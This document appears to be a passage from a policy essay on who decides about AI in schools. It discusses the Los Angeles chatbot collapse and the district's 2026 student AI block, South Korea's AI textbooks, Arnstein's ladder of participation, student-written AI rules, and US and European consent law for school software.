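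Three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and changed its leadership. The news came out days after Carvalho praised the district's work with the company at a major education conference, according to EdWeek Market Brief (2024). The district paused the chatbot, Ed, which had never fully launched, Government Technology reports. A whistleblower had raised concerns about how Ed handled student data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that August or September; accounts differ on the month.

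In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They accused her of lying to investors and spending some of the money on her wedding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). Because the case is about investors, Los Angeles families would not learn from a conviction why their district picked a company close to collapse or what happened to their children's data.

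The board voted on the contract for Ed, as happens with larger contracts in New York, so Ed's failure is a warning that a vote can miss problems. Board members can see a supplier's price and the length of the contract on the agenda, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the company will exist in a year. If they rely on staff to judge that, they depend on the staff having checked.

AllHere also seems to have had a say before the public did. The 74, a news site that covers American education, obtained an invitation to a January meeting between administrators and AllHere's leaders, five months before the contract vote. Debra Kerr, a consultant who helped sell the chatbot and a longtime friend of Carvalho, had called the meeting. The 74 could not confirm that it took place. Carvalho had said that he played no part in choosing AllHere and that it won through the bidding the law requires.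 The invitation does not disprove that, but it is a reason to ask whether he was involved.

The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office on 25 February 2026, and two days later the district put him on paid leave. Law enforcement sources told reporters that the investigation concerned, at least in part, his dealings with a subcontractor that had brought in the chatbot. The Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reports that he denied wrongdoing and asked for his job back. He resigned on 21 June. Education Week reported that prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr when he resigned.

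The Los Angeles district said it owned Ed, and in November 2024 it still hoped to salvage the chatbot. Owning software is of little use without people who can run it, so it makes sense for a district to check that it will have them before signing a contract. In this case the most visible consequence for anyone in charge came through a criminal investigation two years after the failure, and school governance ought to work faster than that.

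### The halt of 2 September 2026

In April 2026 the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to have the district write a screen-time policy with limits for each grade and no student devices up to first grade (Langreo and Prothero, *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*, 2026). The board adopted the policy in June. In the same vote it created a committee on generative AI, which was to recommend rules for the full board to vote on in 2027 (Dale, LAist, 2026).

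Until then the existing AI rules appeared to remain in force. Students aged 13 and over could use approved tools once they completed a lesson on digital citizenship and read the district's policy on responsible use. Dale described this as current policy on 1 September, and so did ABC7 on the morning of 2 September, a few hours before the committee first met.

At that meeting the chief academic officer and the head of technology told members that the district was already blocking generative AI for all students on its devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators had done this on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote on screen time. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had believed that last year's policy still applied, and called the announcement "breaking news here in the committee." Her colleague Nick Melvoin noted that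 the decision "didn't really come from the board" and expressed some discomfort, though neither objected to the halt itself.

Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, which had campaigned for the screen-time limits, had come to demand a moratorium and learned that they had one. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, put aside her prepared statement and thanked the staff for listening to the evidence.

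The Los Angeles halt was a top-down decision, although the parents who spoke had asked for it and their campaign may well have influenced the administrators. Under the definition, everyone who must live with the decision counts, including a seventeen-year-old who used an approved tool under the old rule and a teacher who had planned lessons around it. They could not argue against the change because nobody had announced it. The elected board had no say either. The halt was therefore more clearly top-down than New York's moratorium, where officials had at least published a draft and taken comments on it.

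The administrators have a reasonable defence. Blocking is easy to reverse, the school year had just begun, and keeping the tools blocked while the committee worked would protect students from products whose value the district could not yet demonstrate. Teachers kept their own access, the board could overrule the staff at any time, and two of the committee's three members seemed content.

The appeal to the June vote is less convincing. The screen-time policy lets students use devices more as they get older, so it is hard to see how it justifies a complete block on AI for eighteen-year-olds. The board had also considered AI that month and referred it to a committee. If administrators thought the matter too urgent to wait, they could have told the board in August and asked it to confirm a temporary block. That would have required a meeting, and judging by Gonez and Melvoin's reaction, the board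 would probably have agreed.

Keeping the block secret was a separate fault, and harder to excuse. While the block was unannounced, the published rules were wrong. Its duration was also unclear. The committee heard that it would last until further notice, but a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive, a trade news site, that it covered the 2026–27 school year.

The halt is also incomplete. The district had no policy yet on students' own devices, although it can track AI use on them when a student is logged in to a school account. The block also could not remove the AI summaries in Google's search results, so the district told students not to interact with them. Klein points out that this instruction does not stop anyone from reading the summaries.

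The committee now has to consult people after the decision has been made. It meets next on 9 December 2026, then three more times by April, and is due to report by the end of the school year. In August it was considering whether to take away older students' access to AI, and now it is considering whether to restore it. People who want a change usually have to make the case for it, so the administrators' decision has shifted that burden onto supporters of student use without a board vote.

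Other places are restricting AI more openly. Axios reported in September that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up to sign a pledge demanding a three-year moratorium. It would be longer than the halt in Los Angeles, but voters could read the pledge before voting.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried to make AI textbooks compulsory nationwide. In 2023 its education ministry announced that AI digital textbooks would enter classrooms in March 2025, starting with mathematics, English and computing in a few year groups and spreading to more subjects by 2028. The software adjusts exercises to a pupil's answers and shows the teacher each pupil's progress, and some titles include a chatbot tutor.

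Korean schools must use government-approved textbooks where they exist, though they can choose between publishers. So once the ministry had classed the software as a textbook, no school could refuse it unless the law or the ministry's plans changed.

The ministry argued largely on grounds of equal access. Korean families spend a great deal on private tutoring, and software that adapted to each child was supposed to give poorer pupils some of the same benefit. Parents worried about screen time and dependence on devices, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition to the National Assembly in 2024 asking for a delay. Teachers' unions objected that the timetable left too little time for training, that nobody had shown the software improved learning, and that it would collect a lot of data about children.

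They had some effect before the launch. In late 2024 the ministry approved 76 titles, but it dropped a few subjects from the plan and postponed others. The opposition majority in the Assembly then voted to reclassify the software as optional teaching material, and the acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025. With the new school year weeks away, the ministry compromised and let schools decide whether to use the software in the first year.

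About a third of South Korean schools signed up for the voluntary scheme. Nearly all schools in the city of Daegu joined, but fewer than a tenth did in Sejong. The gap probably reflects the attitudes of regional education offices more than those of individual teachers. A scheme can be voluntary nationally but still top-down within a region if the regional office leaves its schools little room to refuse.

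South Korea elected a new president, Lee Jae-myung, in June 2025. On 4 August the Assembly again voted to reclassify the textbooks as supplementary material, by 162 votes to 87, and this time the change became law. Schools may still use the textbooks if they want to and can pay for them, but the number doing so then fell from roughly 4,100 in the spring term to 2,100 in the autumn. The press estimated that the government had spent about 1.2 trillion won (around $850 million), and publishers said they had invested about 800 billion won more.

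The reclassification also came from the capital, but the Assembly acted in public after more than a year of open dispute, and its law gave schools back the choice that the ministry's plan had taken away. The change still hurt teachers who had built a year's lessons around the software and learned between terms that it had lost its status. It also hurt publishers, who had spent money relying on the ministry's assurance that every school would need a textbook.

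The Korean plan is a useful test of the premises about vetting and bargaining. The ministry vetted the titles through a formal approval process, but this could not supply the classroom evidence teachers were asking for, because hardly any classroom had used them. A compulsory national market gave the state enormous bargaining power in theory, but it also committed the state to a group of suppliers before it knew whether schools wanted the product, which made backing out expensive. A trial in a few hundred willing schools would have cost far less, and the ministry might have learned from it in 2024 what it learned in 2025.

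Voters got to judge the government that had launched the plan, but the election was about many other things, which made it an imprecise way to hold anyone responsible for the textbooks. The minister in charge left office with that government, and his successors inherited the dispute with the publishers.

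## Consultation and when it changes a decision

A district that consults parents asks for their views before deciding but keeps the power to decide. It can listen to a parent, reject her view and still have consulted her properly. This makes a real consultation hard to tell from a sham, because the district may reject her view in either case.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known way of sorting these cases comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the American housing department on Model Cities, a programme for poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The table starts at the bottom of the ladder, and its school examples are invented.

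| Rung | What officials do | In a school |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put people on a committee in order to win their support | A district shows three parents the supplier's demonstration, then prints their names in a press release |
| 2. Therapy | Treat an objection as a fault in the objector | Parents who complain about a chatbot get an invitation to a workshop on overcoming fear of technology |
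| 3. Informing | Tell people, with no channel for a reply | A letter on Friday announces a tool that starts on Monday |
| 4. Consultation | Ask for views, with no assurance of using them | An online survey asks about a draft AI policy |
| 5. Placation | Offer a few seats and keep the right to decide | One student sits on a committee of eleven that chooses tutoring software |
| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | A tool goes to the board only if a joint committee of parents, teachers and administrators agrees |
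| 7. Delegated power | Give people a majority or a veto over one programme | Parents and teachers hold most seats on the panel that picks AI tools for the lower grades |
| 8. Citizen control | Leave the whole programme to the people it serves | A community runs its own school and chooses its software |

Arnstein classed manipulation and therapy as non-participation, informing, consultation and placation as tokenism, and partnership and the levels above it as "citizen power". According to the campaigner Leonie Haimson, New York's working group on AI got no further than tokenism.

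Arnstein's example of therapy is a case in Pennsylvania, where a baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home. When the father complained, the local anti-poverty agency invited him to sessions on child care. Her example of poor consultation is a series of surveys in which mothers in poor areas said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else was on offer, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. A survey that asks parents which of two AI tutors they prefer has the same flaw if they can't answer "neither".

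Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the Model Cities program shared power with residents to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money, then asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. They refused until the city gave them time to rewrite the part on participation. The new version gave residents five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and let them block plans from going to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences.

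### Whether higher is better

The standard criticism of Arnstein's ladder is that it implies more citizen control is always better. Checking whether a chatbot leaks essays takes a security specialist, and a panel with a parent majority may not have one. Citizens in charge can also treat other citizens badly. If parents who dislike screens ran everything at Alder Park, a deaf pupil who relies on automatic captions would need someone with authority over them to protect her. Arnstein listed objections to community control, including that it costs more, breaks up public services and lets opportunists exploit the poor. She replied that its advocates had seen every other remedy fail.

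That reply is weaker for parents in general than for the people she was writing about, who had been shut out of politics. The parents who fill a school board meeting may be the best-connected in the district, and letting them decide could reduce the influence of families who were at work that evening. A better reply is that the ladder measures power, not the quality of decisions. A district can sensibly consult parents on encryption standards but share with them the decision on whether eight-year-olds should use chatbots. The ladder is still useful for noticing when a district calls a survey a partnership.

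Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation puts all consultations on one rung, which is its main drawback for judging them. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials held a large and mostly hostile meeting on a plan they had already drafted, told residents that the meeting was participation, and asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit services instead. The Denver residents had no more formal power than those in New Haven, but they changed the plan.

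### Four tests

A comment can change a decision only under certain conditions, and each of them gives a test of whether a consultation is real.

Consultation can change a decision only if it happens before the decision is made. Once a district has signed a three-year contract, comments can affect how teachers use the tool but not whether the district buys it. Officials can also claim that it is too early to consult. New Haven officials told residents that they would be deeply involved once the money had arrived.

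Participants must see the contract and the evidence. Arnstein describes residents signing in support of a $2 million-a-year service centre without learning that it would only refer them to the same waiting lines across town. For classroom software, participants most need to know what data the company collects, whether it can add features without asking, what leaving would cost and what independent evidence there is that the tool helps pupils learn. A district can black out the supplier's legitimate secrets and publish the rest.

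The decision-maker must respond to comments in writing so that other people can check the reasons for the decision. The response need not agree with anyone, and a district that receives 500 comments can address the main arguments instead of replying to each person. New York state law already requires such a response for some school policies.

Finally, consultation can change a decision only if part of that decision is still open. The district should list the open parts in advance, for restrictions as well as for new uses. Even after an emergency shutdown, it can invite comment on the arrangements for pupils halfway through their coursework.

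Passing all four does not guarantee that the decision is good, or even that officials considered the comments. An official can publish reasons for a choice she would have made anyway. An unchanged plan does not prove that officials ignored the comments either, because the comments may have supported it.

### A consultation at Alder Park

Suppose the Alder Park district withdrew its leaky writing assistant in February and wants a new one for September. In May it runs a three-week consultation with an online form and one evening meeting. It sends the link to 6,400 families, and 212 reply. In June it publishes a page headed "What we heard", which reports that 61% of respondents support a writing assistant. It then signs the contract and announces two changes: the tool will start in October, and parents may opt out.

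The district narrowly passes on timing. The superintendent had signed a letter of intent in April but could cancel it without charge until the end of June.

The consultation did not give families adequate evidence. They received a two-page summary that the supplier had written. One mother asked for the contract and got it after the meeting, two days before the consultation closed. She found a clause that let the supplier add features without notice, but she could only raise it on the consultation form.

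The page also doesn't answer the fourteen parents who had asked who would warn them about another leak, a reasonable question after the one in February. It gives percentages but has no information about leaks. The 61% is less impressive than it looks, since it represents 129 replies, or 2% of the families.

The evidence is mixed on whether the consultation could change anything. The comments led to the opt-out, but the October start was due to the IT manager's warning in April that the accounts would not be ready by September.

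Attaching the contract to the first email and writing one page on leaks would have taken little effort and fixed most of this. The district would also have had to think of asking the students, who received no form even though some had lost drafts when it withdrew the old tool.

### Students who wrote the rules

In two 2026 studies, students drafted rules themselves rather than only commenting on them. The first, *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026), describes three workshops at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in spring 2025. Eight of the 21 graduate students who had just taken the same design course took part. Two fellow students led the sessions with no faculty present, and the organisers paid participants $20 an hour. Each participant drafted rules on five topics, mostly from a list of 24 that the organisers had prepared. The organisers merged and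 reworded the 40 drafts into ten recommendations, checking the wording with participants, who turned the recommendations into a printed booklet.

The students were more candid than they might have been in a university survey. One said that ChatGPT had done 80 to 90% of some assignments. Others avoided asking what a rule allowed because the question might sound like a confession. They recommended examples of acceptable use for each assignment, a short note on how they had used AI in place of full chat logs, and the same openness from teachers that teachers expect of students. They also proposed capping AI's share of any assignment at 50%, a compromise between participants who wanted 30% and others who thought percentages irrelevant. When they tried the cap in a design exercise, one found it too rigid and the group could not agree on how to measure it, problems that a committee might have missed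 if it had only discussed the rule.

The course's professor, who co-wrote the paper, applied the recommendations the next time the course ran. Several colleagues used the booklet in their classes, and the organisers distributed more than 300 copies. However, Seki and colleagues report no change in the university's policy. The study involved only eight volunteers from one course, so it cannot show what students in general want. The organisers also influenced the result. One student's draft recommended keeping AI out of the early stages of design so that the ideas would be the students' own. The organisers say they revised this draft in light of research on AI's potential to help with early ideas, and the final list includes advice on brainstorming with AI.

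The other study, *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026), describes rules that students wrote for their teacher. In Pisan's own course at the University of Washington Bothell, 44 of the 46 students spent an hour in groups writing a "Student Bill of AI Rights". The groups settled on the same three rules: teachers should disclose where they use AI, students should be able to appeal any AI grade to a human without penalty, and the teacher should personally solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. Pisan promised to follow them.

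He acknowledges that he generated the exercise with Google's Gemini, which gave those three rights as examples. It also cited three outside sources, but when he checked them later, none supported what the exercise claimed, so his students had deliberated on faulty evidence without knowing it.

Pisan, who had abolished exams and required students to use AI, later asked them to design a fair grading policy for such a course. Most groups brought back some form of supervised test, but he writes that he is not yet willing to adopt this fully. He had accepted the advice that his own exercise suggested, but he held back on the advice that surprised him. He may be right about exams, but a consultation is most useful when the decision-maker learns something unexpected from it, so his response to the exam proposal is the better test of whether consultation changes decisions. The bill of rights did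 not end the complaints. One student wrote in the course evaluation that "it felt like I was being taught by Claude". Pisan makes no claim about effects on learning, and only he could enforce the rights.

### Australia and Ghana

A university course is small enough for everyone to meet in one room, but a school system needs other methods. Gulson, Knight and colleagues tried two at the University of Sydney in 2024 and describe them in *Governing AI in education* (2026). Technical experts usually audit AI products alone, but in March teachers, principals, officials, academics and technology companies practised a participatory audit. They took existing classroom products, listed the groups each would affect, looked for ways it might treat them unfairly and drafted checks for schools to use.

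In October a mixed group that included students played the AI Fairness Game. Teams represented invented schools with different budgets, and members played a principal, a teacher or a student. Within its budget, each team had to respond to cases such as facial recognition by banning a use, paying for an alternative without AI or setting up an oversight body. Most participants thought the game led to an inclusive discussion. One said an actual student's account was "obviously the most credible answer", which is an argument against relying on adults to play students.

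The game was meant to help people understand existing policy options, and its schools were fictional, so players had no real decision to change. Participants' approval is also weak evidence, because people who agree to attend a workshop tend to favor such events already. The paper's more concrete proposals for government include a permanent advisory council and panels of educators and students that would test and score products before a school system buys them. Such a panel would meet the tests on timing and evidence, though officials would still have to explain in writing why they overruled it.

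It is hard to find out afterwards who took part in a decision. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026), in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, examined Ghana's national AI strategy, which the president launched in April 2026. Education is the first of the strategy's eight pillars, with the aim of training more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033. The researchers coded the education passages against their own framework, partly to see whose contributions were visible. The strategy's acknowledgements thank ministries and agencies. Teachers appear mainly as people to train, and parents, students and teaching unions are barely visible as contributors.

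This finding covers only what a document records. A ministry can consult teachers without acknowledging them, and the researchers note that some consultation reports may not have been public. Their method therefore cannot support their conclusion that the engagement itself lacked extensive representation of teachers and families. Being named in a document also proves little. The California Department of Education states that it wrote its model AI policy "with input from educational stakeholders", but that phrase does not show what the input changed.

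### What surveys show about who gets asked

Survey evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether schools consulted parents, students and teachers is mostly indirect. RAND's 2025 figure for AI policies in American schools does not show who helped write them. Few of the teenagers who told Common Sense Media that they did not know or understand their school's AI rules can have helped write them, so many students probably had no say. This is an inference, because the figure does not measure consultation. A school might have consulted a dozen pupils and told nobody else, and a pupil who knows the rules may only have read a notice.

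Neither figure covers parents, whose involvement is easier to see in single districts, such as ABC Unified in California, which holds quarterly roundtables. In higher education, the American Association of University Professors has surveyed academics about their part in such decisions. EDUCAUSE Review's *In the Room Where It Happens* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than 40% of institutions had an acceptable-use policy for AI, and adds that it is unclear who gets to help write one. Its four contributors work in higher education and judge that most institutions do not prioritize involving a wide range of people, though they base this on what they have seen at dozens of institutions, not on a representative sample.

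### Objections

People choose whether to answer a consultation, and those who do tend to have spare time and strong opinions. In Model Cities, Arnstein's sources found that the residents involved were mostly upwardly mobile and that the young and the very poor were largely missing. This is a good reason to distrust percentages such as Alder Park's 61%, but a much weaker reason to distrust arguments, because the clause that one mother found in the contract exists whether or not she is typical. Organisers can also seek out people who stayed away, as the Maryland researchers did when they interviewed two students who had declined the workshops because of their views on AI or a clash of dates. One of the ten students they heard from used no AI tools and thought it unfair to have to pay for a class subscription, an objection that enthusiasts might easily have overlooked.

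People also get tired of being consulted. Some Model Cities residents were going to three to five meetings a week, and one woman told surveyors of Arnstein's time that "nothing ever happens with those damned questions". Gulson and colleagues link fatigue to asking people too often without clear results. Holding fewer consultations and answering each in writing would therefore help more than shortening the forms. So would paying participants, as in Philadelphia, where residents received $7 a meeting. A district doesn't need to consult on every software update, but it should consult before buying a product that every pupil will have to use. Delay matters because AI products change quickly, but a three-week consultation is short compared with a three-year contract.

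The most serious objection is that consultation helps officials to legitimise a choice they have already made. Arnstein thought that participation without power lets officials claim that they considered every side. If she is right, parents who take part in a sham consultation may do more harm than parents who stay at home, because officials can publicise their participation. The four tests offer a partial defence, since people can apply most of them before agreeing to take part. They can ask to see the contract and ask what is still open. If nothing is, they can decline and say why in public. Officials also cannot always control a consultation once it starts, as the comment period on New York's draft rules showed.

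### A sample policy in Massachusetts

Massachusetts is a natural place to try a local check on AI products, because the state neither recommends nor requires AI in schools. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Guidance for Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Education*, "those decisions remain with local leaders". On 30 November 2026 the Boston broadcaster GBH interviewed Shaleen Title, director of the Parabola Center, a campaigning organisation, about a new sample policy meant to help school communities vet AI products (Wintersmith and Rath, *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*, 2026).

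The policy is probably the Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model for local school districts. Under it, a district would have to see independent evidence that an AI tool meets set standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness before letting students use the tool. The Parabola Center presents this as the long-term step after moratoriums like New York's.

Such a rule would fix the worst fault in Alder Park's consultation, where families saw only what the supplier had written. It would not by itself give anyone a say, because a district could gather the evidence and let its own staff judge it in private. The standards might also keep out good new products. New products have little classroom evidence, as was the case with South Korea's AI textbooks, so a district with strict rules would need a way to run small trials. The Parabola Center accepts that its standards are high and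 argues that children's education justifies them.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teaching union, offers a separate model in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a campaign toolkit from November. It includes a sample district policy and draft resolutions for school committees, one of them for a moratorium on student-facing AI. The union, which represents 117,000 educators, wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand the risks, so its drafts are an opening position in a campaign. The toolkit also contains sample information requests and a formal demand to bargain. A union local can use these to press for documents and negotiate terms, while parents and students in the same district may have only the comment form.

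## Consent by parents and students

The Alder Park district could read families' comments and sign the contract anyway. If it had needed their consent, no child could have had an account until her parents agreed, and parents could have refused without giving a reason. It therefore matters a lot whether the permission a school collects is genuine.

### A homework task due on Thursday

Doctors, lawyers and philosophers worked out most of the theory of consent for medical treatment and research. On the usual account, consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, is competent to judge, agrees to a specific purpose and can withdraw later.

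A history teacher might tell a class of 14-year-olds to ask a chatbot why the First World War began and to bring the conversation to school. A student who does this at home is following an instruction, so it is unclear whether she has consented.

A student who uses a chatbot for schoolwork probably doesn't know how long the company keeps her words, whether it uses them to improve its products, or how often the chatbot gets facts wrong. Her parents may not be able to help. In a survey reported by Education Week, only a fifth of parents felt they understood the privacy risks of AI tools and could keep their child's data safe, while 41% tried to keep up but had gaps in their knowledge. Her teacher may not know either, since 82% of American teachers have had no formal guidance on using AI at work, according to a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey cited by K-12 Dive. Of the conditions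 for consent, understanding is the easiest for a school to improve. Patients can consent to an operation without knowing how to perform it, and a page in plain English would tell a family most of what they need to know.

The homework most clearly fails the requirement that students be free to refuse, because it is compulsory and Mina loses marks if she skips it. A teacher who accepted an answer based on a library book would give her a real choice, provided she knew about the option beforehand and he didn't think less of her for taking it.

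A student's competence to consent depends on the decision as well as on her age. A 14-year-old can understand that a company will store what she writes in a history essay. She is less able to judge how she will feel at 25 about having told a chatbot about her mood every morning.

If Mina, a student, agreed to use a chatbot for one piece of history homework, she did not agree to use it for English essays, and certainly not to let the company train a new model on her writing. She can stop using it whenever she likes, but her account and text remain until someone deletes them. Once a company has trained a model on her text, removing it from the model is very hard, so an honest consent form would state this before she starts.

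Mina logs in because she has to, so her login doesn't count as consent. That doesn't make the homework wrong, since schools compel children to do many things and are often right to. But the school has to rely on its own authority or on her parents' agreement.

### The case for asking parents

An advocate of parental consent can argue from four premises:

1. A child who cannot yet judge a serious risk needs an adult to judge it for her.
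2. Her parents are normally the right adults, because they know her and will live with the results.
3. A classroom chatbot carries a risk of this kind, since it sends a child's words to a company and answers with text that no teacher has checked.
4. The school cannot stand in for the parents, because it has interests of its own, such as saving staff time or justifying a purchase.

If all four are true, the school should get the parents' permission before it gives a child the tool.

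Georgetown professor Meg Leta Jones wants local schools to make decisions about AI with parents taking part, and her own experience supports involving them. In *AI is the Latest Threat to Parental Rights in Education*, she describes an online registration form with a box for agreeing that her children would receive school devices and network access. She left it blank. When she followed up, administrators told her that technology was part of the curriculum, that teachers could not run a lesson in two different ways, and that parents could not opt out. Such a form is worse than no form, because it records consent from every parent who ticked the box without knowing that it made no difference.

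The most common objection to requiring consent because of risk is that schools don't ask permission for textbooks, which also influence children and sometimes contain mistakes. Part of the answer is that a textbook is the same for every reader and parents can read it in advance, while nobody can read a chatbot's answers before it gives them. A textbook also keeps no record of the child. These are good reasons, but the one about records also applies to ordinary maths software, which has recorded children's mistakes for years, usually without schools asking parents. Anyone who wants consent because of data collection should want it for that software too, so the case for requiring it only for generative AI has to rely on its unpredictable answers.

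Refusing consent can also hurt the child. If 24 pupils discuss their chatbot conversations while another fills in a worksheet at the back because her parents refused, her data is protected but her lesson is worse. Schools can reduce this harm with a good alternative activity, but cannot always remove it. The harm doesn't justify ignoring the parents, since the school designed the lesson that left her out. The objection to letting parents refuse is strongest when the tool teaches something the worksheet does not.

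Adolescents have the strongest case against leaving consent to their parents, because that assumes a child cannot judge for herself. The assumption is plausible for a seven-year-old but doubtful by seventeen. In 1985 Britain's highest court held in the Gillick case that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, says that a child's views should carry weight according to her age and maturity. A 16-year-old who can consent to medical treatment should arguably also have a say in whether she uses a chatbot to study French.

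A parent may agree to a tool when the pupil objects, or refuse when the pupil wants to use it. For older pupils, a sensible rule is that the school needs both to agree before it requires a tool, since refusing does little harm if a decent alternative exists. This rule still lets a cautious parent overrule a 17-year-old who wants to use the tool. A school could reasonably let pupils of that age decide alone about tools with modest risks, much as it lets them choose their subjects.

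Parents may also judge badly. A parent who cannot assess a supplier's security does not protect a child by signing a form, and may feel reassured by having signed it. A district that sends home a form instead of checking the product shifts that work to people less able to do it. Schools should check each product first, then ask for permission as an extra safeguard for those that pass.

### How American law lets the school agree

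In practice, schools in the United States can proceed without a parent's signature under two federal laws that appear to give parents the power of consent.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, lets parents see their child's school records and generally requires their written consent before a school discloses those records to anyone else. One exception covers "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in the records. Under the education department's regulations, a company can count as a school official if it does a job that the school's own staff would otherwise do, if the school directly controls how it uses and keeps the records, and if it does not pass them on or use them for anything else. The school must also tell parents each year whom it treats as an official.

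A supplier that comments on drafts under a negotiated contract might well qualify for the exception, since commenting on drafts is teachers' work. A free account that a teacher opened by clicking "I agree" is much harder to fit in, because the school controls very little. Jones argues that the department has stretched an exception meant for teachers and counsellors until it routinely covers technology companies.

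Parents also have little recourse if a school gets this wrong. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot sue under FERPA, and the department's main penalty is withdrawing federal money from the school. Parents filed more than a dozen complaints in 2021, and according to Jones, the department said it would not enforce the law because losing the money would hurt students.

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting these children's personal information, must first get verifiable consent from a parent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long advised that a school may consent in the parents' place if the company uses the information only for education. Jones traces this idea to a statement accompanying the original 1999 rule and to 2020 guidance,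 and objects that Congress never wrote it into the law.

In 2024 the FTC proposed to turn this advice into a formal rule. The proposal would also have required contracts that put the school in control of the data, according to *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The final amendments, published in April 2025, left out the whole exception. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) says this was because the education department was planning changes to the FERPA regulations that might conflict with the exception. The Public Interest Privacy Center, an American non-profit, calls this "a flimsy excuse" in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, because the department might never make those changes.

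The advice therefore still stands, without the duties that would have come with it. The law firm summary Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) notes that the FTC will continue to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. Other parts of the amendments help parents. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of them, including a requirement to get separate consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties when the service doesn't need the disclosure. The FTC said this includes disclosure for training AI. Since a school can consent only to educational uses, it presumably cannot consent to that disclosure on parents' behalf.

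Some companies have claimed that schools can agree to more than data collection on parents' behalf. Parents sued IXL Learning, which sells practice software, alleging that it had collected their children's data illegally. Jones reports that IXL responded that schools had acted as the parents' agents and had bound them to settle disputes by private arbitration. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later the agency's chairman, wrote that this argument "does not pass the smell test". He was surely right, because a school's permission to collect quiz answers is a poor basis for denying a family the right to go to court. Parents have also sued other suppliers, including Google, over data from school software.

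Jones wants the FTC to withdraw its guidance so that companies have to ask parents directly. The Public Interest Privacy Center warns that this would leave parents to assess complicated data risks themselves, and the survey of parents supports this warning. The two positions could be reconciled if schools kept their duty to vet products and negotiate contracts, and lost only the power to consent for a parent who has refused.

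Mina is 14, so COPPA does not cover her, and FERPA does not require her parents' permission if the supplier qualifies as a school official. Whether anyone has to ask her family depends on her state.

### Europe asks a different question

European privacy law is stricter about consent, so schools there rely on it less. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give. The preamble adds that consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as the main example. A state school has power over its pupils' marks and must educate them whether or not they consent.

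In autumn 2018 a school in Skellefteå, Sweden, tried out facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils, whose families had agreed. The Swedish privacy authority fined the municipality anyway in August 2019, holding that pupils depend on their school and could not agree freely. Consent can still be valid for optional activities. The European Data Protection Board, the EU's body of privacy regulators, gives the example of photographs for a printed school magazine, which pupils can refuse without losing anything.

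For ordinary teaching, a state school normally relies on a legal basis other than consent, namely that the processing is necessary for a public-interest task the law has given it. The school doesn't need parents' signatures, but it must show that the processing is necessary and that national law covers it, which an American school with a signed form might never have to do. Families also have a right to object, and the school must then show compelling grounds for continuing.

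When processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk, the school authority must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. In it, the authority describes what will happen to the data, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out how to reduce them. The authority should also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", a loose phrase that lets many authorities skip this step. A good assessment would reveal problems that a parent could not find, such as a clause that lets the supplier reuse essays. However, the authority is assessing its own plans, and a regulator may never read the assessment.

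In Denmark, a father in Helsingør complained after learning that the school's Google account had exposed his young son's name on YouTube. The Danish data protection authority ordered the municipality to assess the risks of its Google laptops and software. In July 2022, dissatisfied with the assessment, it banned the municipality from using the laptops and software to process pupils' data. Schools had to start the new school year without the laptops. In September, the authority suspended the ban while the municipality corrected its documentation.

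In January 2024 the authority went further and issued orders to 53 municipalities, more than half of those in Denmark. It found that school law allowed them to give Google pupils' data so that the company could provide the service and keep it secure, but not so that it could improve its own products or develop new features. The authority gave the municipalities until August to stop sharing data for product improvement and development. They could change what they sent, get Google to change how it used the data, or ask parliament for a new law. By that summer the municipalities reported that Google had agreed to new terms that ended the disputed uses.

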